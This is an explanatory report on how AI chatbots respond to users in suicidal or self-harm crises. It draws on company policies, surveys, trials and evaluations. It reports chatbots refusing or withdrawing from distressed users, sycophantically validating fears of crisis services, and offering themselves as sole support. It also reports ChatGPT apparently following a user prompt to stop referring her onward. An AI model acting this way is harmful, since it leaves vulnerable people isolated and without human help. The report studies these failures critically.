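In internal tests on long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. In tests across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. As in 2025, OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 30% to 45%. A gain that large also suggests that the model had been missing many of these cases after the October retraining.

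#### When the user turns down help

The Spec gives little direct guidance for a user who knows about 988 but doesn't want to use it. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to encourage further support gently and "when appropriate", and always to advise immediate help if the person is in imminent danger. Combined with the instruction never to quit, this implies that the model should keep talking, press less for outside help while the danger is moderate, and suggest it again if the danger grows. The self-harm and mental health passages don't specify how many times to suggest help, or what to try after a refusal.

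Two of OpenAI's examples come closer. In one from the Spec, a user feels like giving up on people and cutting off all their friends. The approved reply says a short break can be all right but silence may leave them lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel or could talk to someone else they trust. In the other, from the announcement of the retraining, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

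That last question resembles the central question in the Koko intervention, and it would suit the man who turns down both the crisis line and his sister. But OpenAI wrote the example for emotional attachment, not for a crisis, and the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked anything like it after a refusal.

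## People who turned to a chatbot in crisis, and whom they turned to next

OpenAI's tests score what ChatGPT writes, so they cannot show what people do after they close the app. In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis to write about the occasion they remembered best, including why they had chosen AI and what they did afterwards. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, of whom six were clinicians and ten were advocates for groups such as young people or rural communities. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

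### Why they chose a chatbot

Of the respondents, 32% said they could not reach a professional or a friend at the time. Some of them had a regular therapist, but crises often come outside office hours. Fear of being judged by other people was a reason for 33%, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden".

That remark suggests a limit to how much a chatbot can help with perceived burdensomeness. Someone who thinks they are too much for other people can confide in a chatbot without testing that belief. They may feel better, but a friend who listened and stayed would have given them evidence that they were wrong.

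Few respondents had nobody to turn to. Only 7.5% had never tried friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never tried family. But 40% of the crises began with an event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. The person someone usually confided in could therefore be the cause of the crisis. One respondent, whose only support was a boyfriend, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with". A chatbot that tells someone in this position to talk to a person they trust needs to ask who that person is.

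Helplines ranked low. More than half of the respondents (52.8%) had never tried one, and only three of those who had tried one said they were often or always likely to use one. By comparison, 60.4% said this of chatbots.

79.2% of respondents were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the conversation they described. This is weak evidence that they were safer, because the most common use was venting (44%), which can be a relief even if nothing changes afterwards.

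The sample is also skewed in favour of chatbots. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America, and accepted only people who had already used AI in a crisis. This excluded anyone who had rung a friend or a helpline and never needed a chatbot, and anyone who had died. Only four respondents described active suicidal ideation, so the study is mostly about people in severe distress rather than in immediate danger.

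### What they did afterwards

According to Ajmani and colleagues, 60% of respondents took a step known to help in a crisis: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Since people can use a coping technique, such as a breathing exercise, on their own, the share who turned to another person was 38%. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers regard as less desirable but still a sign that the danger had eased.

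The study had no comparison group that could show how much of the 38% is due to the chatbot. People who write to a chatbot in a crisis have already decided to look for help, and some of them would have talked to a friend anyway, perhaps sooner.

None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to bed. With so few people, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Most respondents were also not suicidal, and may have thought that crisis lines were for people worse off. This is reason to doubt that repeating the number helps people like these, but it is weak evidence about people who are close to acting on suicidal thoughts.

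### Readiness as the test of a good reply

Ajmani and colleagues propose judging a chatbot's response to a crisis by whether it leaves the person more prepared to take a positive step and less likely to take any harmful step they had in mind.

The researchers base this on the stages of change model, a theory of how people change their behaviour. Someone in the contemplation stage accepts that there is a problem but isn't ready to act. They build up the ability to act in the preparation stage, then act in the action stage. The researchers place most people who write to a chatbot in crisis at contemplation. To follow up on a cold referral, these people would have to go straight to action, which may be why so few do.

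The chatbot could instead help the person prepare to reach out. One expert suggested asking whether there is somewhere or someone the person could turn to the next day. Others suggested naming people who might be supportive, practising what to say, or explaining how common such distress is. If the man in the example had decided to tell his sister and worked out his first sentence, he would be closer to telling her, and the chatbot would not have failed even if he didn't ring her that night.

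The test gives a chatbot credit for useful conversations that do not end in a phone call. But readiness is hard to observe, and Ajmani and colleagues did not measure it before and after the conversations. Someone can also prepare indefinitely. If the man rehearsed the same call every night for three months, each conversation might leave him feeling a little readier even though he still hadn't told his sister anything.

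The researchers recognize part of this problem. They want chatbots to detect signs of over-reliance, such as repeated disclosures of a crisis or long avoidance of other people, and then encourage human contact without cutting off access. They also warn that gradual preparation may be wrong for someone who needs immediate help.

### How a refusal feels

Some users never get as far as preparation because the chatbot turns them away. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support. The study defines refusal broadly to include replies that change the subject.

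Several of the users took refusals personally. One said, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another felt betrayed and, even after accepting that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, "still felt like nobody could help me". For at least some people, then, a chatbot's refusal hurts much more than a failed web search.

The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened earlier. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot. When developers have a chatbot refuse in the expectation that people will seek human help, people may turn to a different chatbot instead.

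Gentler wording did not always help. One woman preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them, while a refusal hidden in friendly paragraphs made her doubt the rest of what the chatbot wrote. She did like an apology from the companion app Replika that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic", which put the fault in the software instead of in her.

The professionals understood why refusals hurt. One said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them". Another thought someone who was already hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But they judged it riskier for an AI to provide crisis support than to refer people to a human. A clinician cited the principle of doing no harm and argued that nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret what the model writes.

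That is a reasonable judgement about the danger of a bad reply, but the case for referring and withdrawing also depends on how many people act on the referral. If almost nobody does, a chatbot that refers and withdraws avoids saying anything harmful but leaves most users with no help. The professionals were not asked to consider uptake figures, and the study did not collect any.

The survey suggests that users and professionals disagree less than the interviews might imply. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated examples of refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, both close to the neutral score of 4. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals might have scored higher.

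Some of the professionals' suggestions would make a referral feel less like a dismissal. A chatbot could ask whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line. It could also ask later whom they had contacted, and encourage them to try again if they hadn't reached out to anyone. One clinician pointed out that when she has to break a client's trust to keep them safe, she can try to repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot can't do this if it has ended the conversation.

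### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Sophie Rottenberg's parents and therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had moved in with her parents, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find the therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, now thinks Sophie was ashamed to be struggling after a life of success.

Reiley gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. Much of it is ordinary, with Rottenberg asking for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. She also used a prompt from Reddit that told ChatGPT to act as a therapist.

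When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave for sharing them and produced a six-step plan. It advised her to talk to a therapist, consider medication and write a safety plan with friends' phone numbers and 988. Most of this is standard advice, but it didn't fit her situation. She already had a therapist but had not told the therapist about the suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT also left her to fill in the safety plan by herself.

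Ursula Whiteside, a suicide-prevention psychologist, read the log for NPR. She would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She also thought that Rottenberg's silence towards her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why". A chatbot could have told Rottenberg that many people in her position had found someone to trust after thinking it impossible, and then helped her work out how to tell her therapist or parents.

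Accounts differ on whether she had tried to prevent referrals. In October 2025 the television station WKBW reported that her prompt told ChatGPT not to send her to professionals or outside resources, and that it seemed to have complied. But the log NPR quotes contains referrals to both. ChatGPT may have followed the instruction only some of the time.

Reiley has also become more confident that the chatbot replaced other people. In the WKBW report, she said the family "won't and can't know" whether her daughter would otherwise have confided in a person. In August 2026, she told NPR that without the chatbot, more would probably have spilled over into her daughter's relationships. Her earlier uncertainty is easier to defend, partly because she also recalled her daughter telling the family that she was not at risk of harming herself.

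Whiteside's criticism of ChatGPT's replies holds either way.

### Does heavy use isolate people?

A single case cannot show whether chatbots generally draw people away from others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

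The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Loneliness can cause heavy use, because someone whose friendships are falling apart has more empty evenings and more to talk about. Time with a chatbot can also replace time with friends. Or something else, such as worsening depression, may lead a person both to withdraw from friends and to talk to a chatbot at night.

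People randomly assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell a little, but the researchers could not tell why because the study had no group that used no chatbot. Participants also used the chatbot far less than the heaviest users do. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the highest individual average was under 28 minutes.

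Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to test whether loneliness predicts chatbot use or the reverse, and found signs of both. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use did predict increased loneliness. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

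*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The follow-up survey measured all of these at the same time, so any of them could have affected the others. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that offers a short-term fix for loneliness.

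#### Trials that change the chatbot or take it away

Randomised trials can establish the direction of causation, at least for the people who take part. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days.

 The companion made no overall difference to their loneliness or their relationships, according to the same 2026 paper.

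The way a chatbot talks seems to matter more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, the warmer versions increased people's sadness at ending a conversation by about 6 points and their reliance on the AI by about 3. People also found these versions more engaging, by 11 points at first but only 4 by the end.

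The subject of the conversation had a larger effect on reliance. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those assigned to politics, and the gap widened over the four weeks. They had no discernible improvement in psychological or social health after a month of use. Conversations about a crisis are emotional, so making the chatbot less charming would not be enough to remove this source of reliance.

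Flattery may add to the problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that readily affirm whatever the user thinks. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world interactions. When offered a choice of chatbot styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

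Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

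This is the best evidence that AI use can displace human contact, but it comes mainly from people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only people willing to stop using it for $40 a week could join, which probably excluded many who depended on it for support. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the researchers adjusted for this.

A disabled woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* expected the opposite for herself. She uses ChatGPT partly to save energy for the people she can see. Without it, she said, she would not "suddenly have a full social calendar" but would be "more alone and more sad". Taking away a chatbot may send someone back to their friends if they have friends they can reach. None of these trials set out to recruit people in crisis, so they cannot show what would happen to someone in crisis who had no one to contact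 at three in the morning.

### People who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive

One of Ajmani's respondents wrote that a chatbot had "acted as a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else". This person was desperate when the conversation began, calmed down during it, and was able to call their regular therapist in the morning.

Accounts of chatbots helping people through a crisis deserve more weight than their small number in the research suggests. When someone dies after confiding in a chatbot, the family may find the log and take it to a journalist or a court, but if the person survives, usually nobody finds or reports the conversation. So news coverage and lawsuits will contain far more failures than successes, whatever the true balance. Surveys are biased the other way, because only survivors can answer them.

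People can also be wrong about what saved them, as some crisis-line callers in a 2025 study by Gould and colleagues seem to have been, and so can chatbot users. But it would be inconsistent to accept this kind of testimony as evidence for crisis lines and dismiss it as evidence for chatbots. There is more of it for crisis lines, because researchers have asked hundreds of callers, while the claim from Ajmani's study rests on one person's written answer.

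The account is also plausible because acute suicidal feelings often ease within hours, so a conversation that lasts that long could prevent a death even if the chatbot did nothing else well. The respondent also had a therapist to call when the office opened.

### Help that leads to other people

Rottenberg also had a therapist and found a chatbot worth returning to. How long someone talks to a chatbot, or how much they like it, therefore cannot show whether it is replacing other people. A better sign is whether anyone else learns about the crisis. Ajmani's respondent contacted someone within hours, while Rottenberg's parents learned of her suicidal thoughts only after her death.

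A chatbot's questions can affect whom a user turns to next. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" leaves the user to work out whom to tell and how. Asking the man in the example whether his sister knows, and what he fears would happen if she did, gives him something specific to think through. He might be afraid that she would panic, or that she would be hurt he hadn't told her sooner, and he would need to start the conversation differently in each case.

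The chatbot also has to follow up. If a user said on Monday that he would ring someone, it could ask on Wednesday how the call went. If it went badly, he needs help to try that person again or choose someone else, because one bad conversation could otherwise convince him that only the chatbot understands him. Sycophancy is particularly harmful here, because a chatbot that agrees his family would never understand makes him feel supported while giving him another reason not to tell them.

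Nightly conversations are not a bad sign in themselves during the first week, when he may have no other way to get through the night. If nobody else knows about the crisis after a month, the conversations have started to replace help from other people, even if every reply was kind and included a crisis line's number. The chatbot should then change its approach, perhaps by offering to help him write a text message if he cannot face a call. Someone with no sister or therapist to contact will need longer, and a first appointment or a single exchange with a text line would be real progress for them.

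## Claude and Character.AI: two ways of stepping back

In 2025, Anthropic and Character.AI both set rules for withdrawing their chatbots, which can be a user's only confidant. In August, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations but told them not to do so when a user might be in imminent danger. Late in the year, Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18, after gradually reducing their daily chat time. Unlike Anthropic's rule, which keeps a conversation open when a user may be in danger, Character.AI's ends the relationship whether or not there is any sign of danger.

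### When Claude may end a conversation

Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) that either model could end a chat in its consumer chat apps. The model could do so if the user asked, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect someone who kept abusing it or demanding harmful material. The user could then send no more messages in that conversation, but could immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke the model, but it kept chatting.

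Anthropic developed the feature mainly for Claude's sake. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters in its own right, and wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end such exchanges when it could.

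Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, even when these concerns apply.

This exception is striking because the withdrawal is so mild. Someone whose chat has ended can start another with Claude seconds later, so if they lost only the service, the exception would protect them from almost nothing. It makes more sense if being cut off can itself hurt a person in crisis, as it hurt the Australian man whose helpline hung up on him. Context may also be lost, since a new chat may contain no sign that the person is in danger. Anthropic says only that it is prioritising users' wellbeing. It also had a more self-interested reason, because a company would find it very hard to defend a chatbot that ended a conversation with someone who then died.

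Without the exception, the rule could easily apply to people in crisis. Some are abusive because they are desperate, and someone who keeps asking for a suicide method is persisting with a harmful request. Claude is supposed to stay in the conversation but refuse to give the method, and OpenAI asks the same of ChatGPT.

It is less clear what Claude should do if someone in imminent danger asks it to end the chat. Read literally, the exception forbids Claude to agree. The user can still close the window, so Claude would do better to ask why they want to stop and what they will do next. The exception also covers only ending the chat, and a model could step back without doing that by answering every message with a phone number. Goel and colleagues would count this as a refusal.

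Outsiders cannot easily check whether the exception still applies. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions of Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 let the model end a chat after one warning if the user mistreated it. The prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, does not mention ending chats. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it described rules much like those of 2025 and attributed them to instructions that Anthropic does not publish. The answer he quotes does not mention people at risk, and a model can be wrong about its own instructions.

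### What happens when Claude stays

Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, Claude should stay engaged and supportive and encourage contact with other people, without acting as a therapist. The protocol bases this on approaches to crisis intervention that treat reducing isolation, helping people manage their emotions and making them feel heard as critical to stabilising them.

Anthropic teaches this behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. In December 2025, the company said it decides which replies to reward using human feedback and material based on its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It was also starting to work with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have been suicidal.

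On Claude.ai, a separate classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. It also reacts to fiction about suicide and to questions about how to help someone else. When it detects one of these, a banner appears with ways to call, text or chat with a trained person. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. A user in Britain would see the Samaritans, and one in the United States would see 988.

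Claude.ai gives the number and keeps talking. The banner is a cold referral because Anthropic passes nothing from the conversation to a helpline, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. This protects people who would not want a stranger to read what they wrote. But the man in the example, who has just found the words for the first time, would have to tell the counsellor everything again.

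After someone sees the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. The pause may keep people from learning to ignore it, as Onie and colleagues suspect searchers do with helpline notices. But if the danger grows during those two hours, only Claude can bring up outside help again, in its replies.

The support can also include a link to a safety plan tool from Koko, now a non-profit. The tool takes about five minutes, needs no account and guides people through the plan one step at a time. It has no access to the conversation, so the man would have to remember to add his sister. Claude can use anything he has already said about her, and could help him decide what to write beside her name.

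*Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* also answers many of the worries that keep people from calling. It tells readers that they don't have to be at breaking point to call, and that helplines generally don't contact relatives, though a responder who sees an immediate, serious risk may make an exception. It suggests an opening line, "I'm not sure where to start". These are good answers, but someone in crisis may never read the support page they are on. The Dutch trial also gives reason to doubt that prepared answers lead many more people to make contact.

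### How well Claude handles these conversations

Staying with a user in danger helps only if the model replies well, and in August 2025 Anthropic was telling Claude Opus 4.1 to stay even though it often replied badly in tests. The model was one of the first two to receive the rule about ending chats. According to Anthropic's December report, it responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt, so people using the app may have got better replies.

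The next generation did better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages and 86% on longer conversations. Anthropic also had the models take over partway through real conversations that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and some of those were poor. A model treats those replies as its own and tends to continue in the same way, so this tests whether it can change course. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

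Opus 4.5 was much worse at recovering from sycophancy. In a similar test on conversations that might have involved it, the model corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says Haiku's pushback could feel excessive to users. So the warmth that makes someone feel heard may also make the model less likely to disagree when they say nobody would understand.

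Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives more recent results. Another Claude model played the user in the longer conversations, and a conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout. The table shows the share of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm, with margins of error in percentage points for the longer conversations.

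| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Single messages, Claude.ai | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

Fable 5.1 handled 94% of the conversations appropriately with Anthropic's system prompt and 60% without it, a difference far larger than the margins of error. Those margins are too wide to rank the models. Anthropic has also updated its tests since Opus 4.5 scored 86%, so the 60% does not show that Claude has got worse.

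Other companies can build apps on Claude, but those apps don't automatically include Claude.ai's prompt or banner. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. Someone who confides in one of these apps depends on its developers having followed that advice, and probably has no way of knowing whether they did.

A system prompt is also easy to change, which makes it quick to fix problems but also to remove useful instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the Claude.ai prompt. According to an AI summary Willison generated of the changes in the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic dropped explicit rules telling Claude not to thank users for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it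 is willing to talk. Anthropic may have moved these rules to the unpublished instructions or decided that the model no longer needed them. In its tests on disordered eating, Anthropic found that the new model was less likely to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant.

Rules like these are hard to get right because the sentence "I'm here for as long as you want to talk" can both help and harm. It reassures someone who expects to be turned away, but if they hear it every night, they have less reason to tell anyone else. A model could say it once, early in a crisis, and then focus on finding out who else could support the person.

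#### Fears about seeking help

Anthropic's reviewers noticed several changes in how Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, talk about getting help. The model was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, as crisis counsellors should. It did not promise that a crisis line would never involve the emergency services. But it sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad memories of crisis services.

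Anthropic considers such statements undesirable in any context, even when the reply goes on to recommend human support. Anthropic is right about amplification, since a chatbot that agrees the last call was awful gives the person another reason not to call again. Validation is a harder case, because some people have had bad calls and it would be dishonest to brush this aside.

A model can also give up on outside help too easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, but Nepal and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the user's first refusal. Both findings can be true. In describing its longer tests in 2025, Anthropic said it wanted models to offer resources "without being overbearing", and a model can meet that standard by dropping the subject.

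Independent testing has found similar progress and gaps. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Anthropic and OpenAI helped make the simulations more realistic by providing anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

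### Leaving before there is a crisis

Character.AI offers role-play, in which a model must either stay in character or respond to the person behind the messages. If models still handle this poorly, a company has a reason to keep young people out of such conversations altogether. Closing the chats also prevents a character from becoming a teenager's only confidant, even one that would have handled a crisis well.

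The closure was a much larger withdrawal than anything Claude can do. When Claude ends a chat, the user can open another immediately. A 15-year-old who had talked to the same character every night lost those conversations until at least age 18.

Anthropic has a similar rule for minors. It requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over, flags accounts for review when someone mentions being younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old might mention their age while telling Claude about suicidal thoughts. Claude should not end that conversation if the danger may be imminent, but Anthropic might disable the account soon afterwards, and the company describes no exception for a young person in crisis.

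#### Does gradual withdrawal avoid abandonment?

A refusal hurts partly because it comes straight after a disclosure, so the person may conclude that their troubles drove the listener away. A closure for everyone under 18 gives them much less reason to think so, because it would have happened whatever they had said. Under Joiner's theory, the closure should therefore do less to reinforce any feeling that they are a burden.

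Shrinking limits also give people time to prepare. A teenager who knows the chats are ending can work out who else to talk to while still having the character for support. Knowing the end date helped participants in Lifeline Australia's four-week programme. Less time with a chatbot can also mean more time with other people, as it did for the adults Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI for two weeks, although most of them had used it for practical tasks.

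But a timetable applies regardless of how a user is doing. If a company has enough young users, some will be in crisis on the day their limit shrinks or their access ends, and they will still lose the relationship when they are in danger. A daily limit can also end a conversation just after someone has spent an hour working up to mentioning suicide.

The plan by Pirkis and colleagues to taper calls to a crisis line would also have given each frequent caller a trained supporter and kept the ordinary line open for emergencies. A limit on minutes alone provides neither. Teenagers who confided in a character because they had nobody else get only advance notice that they will lose it. Some will move to another chatbot, as an adult in *Beyond the Single Turn* did after ChatGPT refused to talk, and the new one may have weaker safeguards.

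The heaviest users are the hardest case because they lose the most when the limits shrink and may also be the people the chats have isolated most. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether heavy use of Character.AI led to isolation or followed from it. If the chats were causing the isolation, waiting would make the eventual loss worse, but if the isolation came first, taking the chats away would leave these users with even less company.

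Gradual withdrawal therefore addresses the surprise and much of the sense of rejection, but it doesn't settle who will be there when a teenager is in crisis. A company could close the characters to minors and still keep something open for emergencies, such as a plain assistant that plays no role, asks about suicide and stays in the conversation while the young person contacts someone. Teenagers would have little reason to fake a crisis to reach it, because it wouldn't bring back the character they missed.

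A company that has decided to shorten its limits could also measure the effects by shortening them for randomly chosen groups at different times. Independent researchers could ask everyone how they were sleeping, whom they had talked to that week and whether they had thought about suicide. The researchers would need to arrange this before any limits are shortened, because once young users have left, the company can no longer tell how they are doing.

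## Experiments on models that withdraw, and how to train a better response

Character.AI decided to close its chats to teenagers. A model can also withdraw without anyone deciding that it should, if each reply does a little less to keep the conversation going. Tests of single replies can easily miss this, because every reply may be polite and none a refusal.

### Kind replies that close the conversation

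In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) looked for withdrawal across whole conversations. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees, 88% of whom had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. Each played several fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025.

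Each client made seven disclosures, one per message, in an order that varied between clients: a stressful event (such as losing a job), hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, past self-injury without intent to die, past suicidal thoughts, and a past suicide attempt. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words and rated the model's reply before sending the next disclosure. They recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the client to say more about the problem.

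Almost all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and only 14% invited the client to keep talking. Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. For replies to a disclosure of self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

As the conversation went on, the model invited less talk about the risk but named it more often, with the odds of naming it rising by 62% for roughly every two turns. On the first turn, it named the risk in an estimated 85% of replies about past self-injury, but only 27% of replies about past suicidal thoughts.

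A kind reply can still sound final. In one exchange, a therapist wrote "I just got fired", and the model expressed sympathy, gave eight pieces of advice and wished the client good luck with the job search. It invited the client to ask for more help but didn't ask any questions.

The experiment cannot establish why the invitations declined. Every turn added a new risk factor, so the effect of the disclosures is mixed up with the effect of a longer conversation. Seven messages about something harmless might have produced the same decline. The therapists also worked through a list and had instructions not to adapt their messages to the model's replies, whereas a real user would probably answer a good question. Only one therapist rated each reply, and the ratings varied a good deal between therapists.

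The figures are also for one open model from 2025. Some of the newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 had nearly the opposite problem. They stopped recommending outside help and offered themselves as the user's support. Those chatbots might score well on Judd's measure of inviting further talk, which does not cover whether anyone else is involved.

The team chose an open model so that other researchers could look inside it for the cause, according to *New Sentio Research*, an account of the study published by Sentio University, where most of the team works. Nobody seems to have done that for OLMo's missing invitations, but there is evidence from other models about outright refusals.

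### Less refusal, but riskier replies

In October 2026, Goel and colleagues tested eight models on about 3,250 social media posts from three collections, all disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They gave each model every post under four conditions: alone, with a label describing what the post contained (such as self-harm or a feeling of being a burden), with a protocol for responding that they had developed with clinicians, and with both the label and the protocol.

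A separate AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal and checked it for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk, agreeing with a harmful belief or giving wrong information about a resource. Response risk is Goel and colleagues' term for the share of replies with at least one fault. The table lists refusals, then response risk, for four of the models on 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

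| Model | Neither | Label only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% / 49.3% | 18.6% / 59.4% | 10.7% / 5.2% | 0.7% / 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% / 55.5% | 1.2% / 71.8% | 1.4% / 2.6% | 0.1% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% / 39.4% | 1.2% / 56.7% | 0.9% / 3.1% | 0.3% / 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% / 17.8% | 0.6% / 18.6% | 0.3% / 2.2% | 0.3% / 1.9% |

Without help, most of the eight models rarely refused, but many of their replies had faults. So a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model handles these messages well.

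The label nearly eliminated Llama's refusals but made its replies riskier. On the Reddit posts, risk rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Results on the other two collections were mixed, with some models improving. On posts from X, the label raised the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these replies offered irrelevant resources or told people to seek more urgent help than they needed.

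This matters for companies that run a separate detector and pass its warning to the model. The warning may stop the model from refusing, but the model must still be able to write a good reply.

#### What the clinicians' protocol did

The protocol alone significantly reduced response risk in 22 of the 24 pairings of model and collection. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the posts from X. Without the label, Gemini overlooked signs of distress more often when it used the protocol than when it didn't. The protocol requires a model to judge for itself how serious a post is, which may be difficult when the post is very short. The protocol and label together significantly reduced risk in all 24 pairings.

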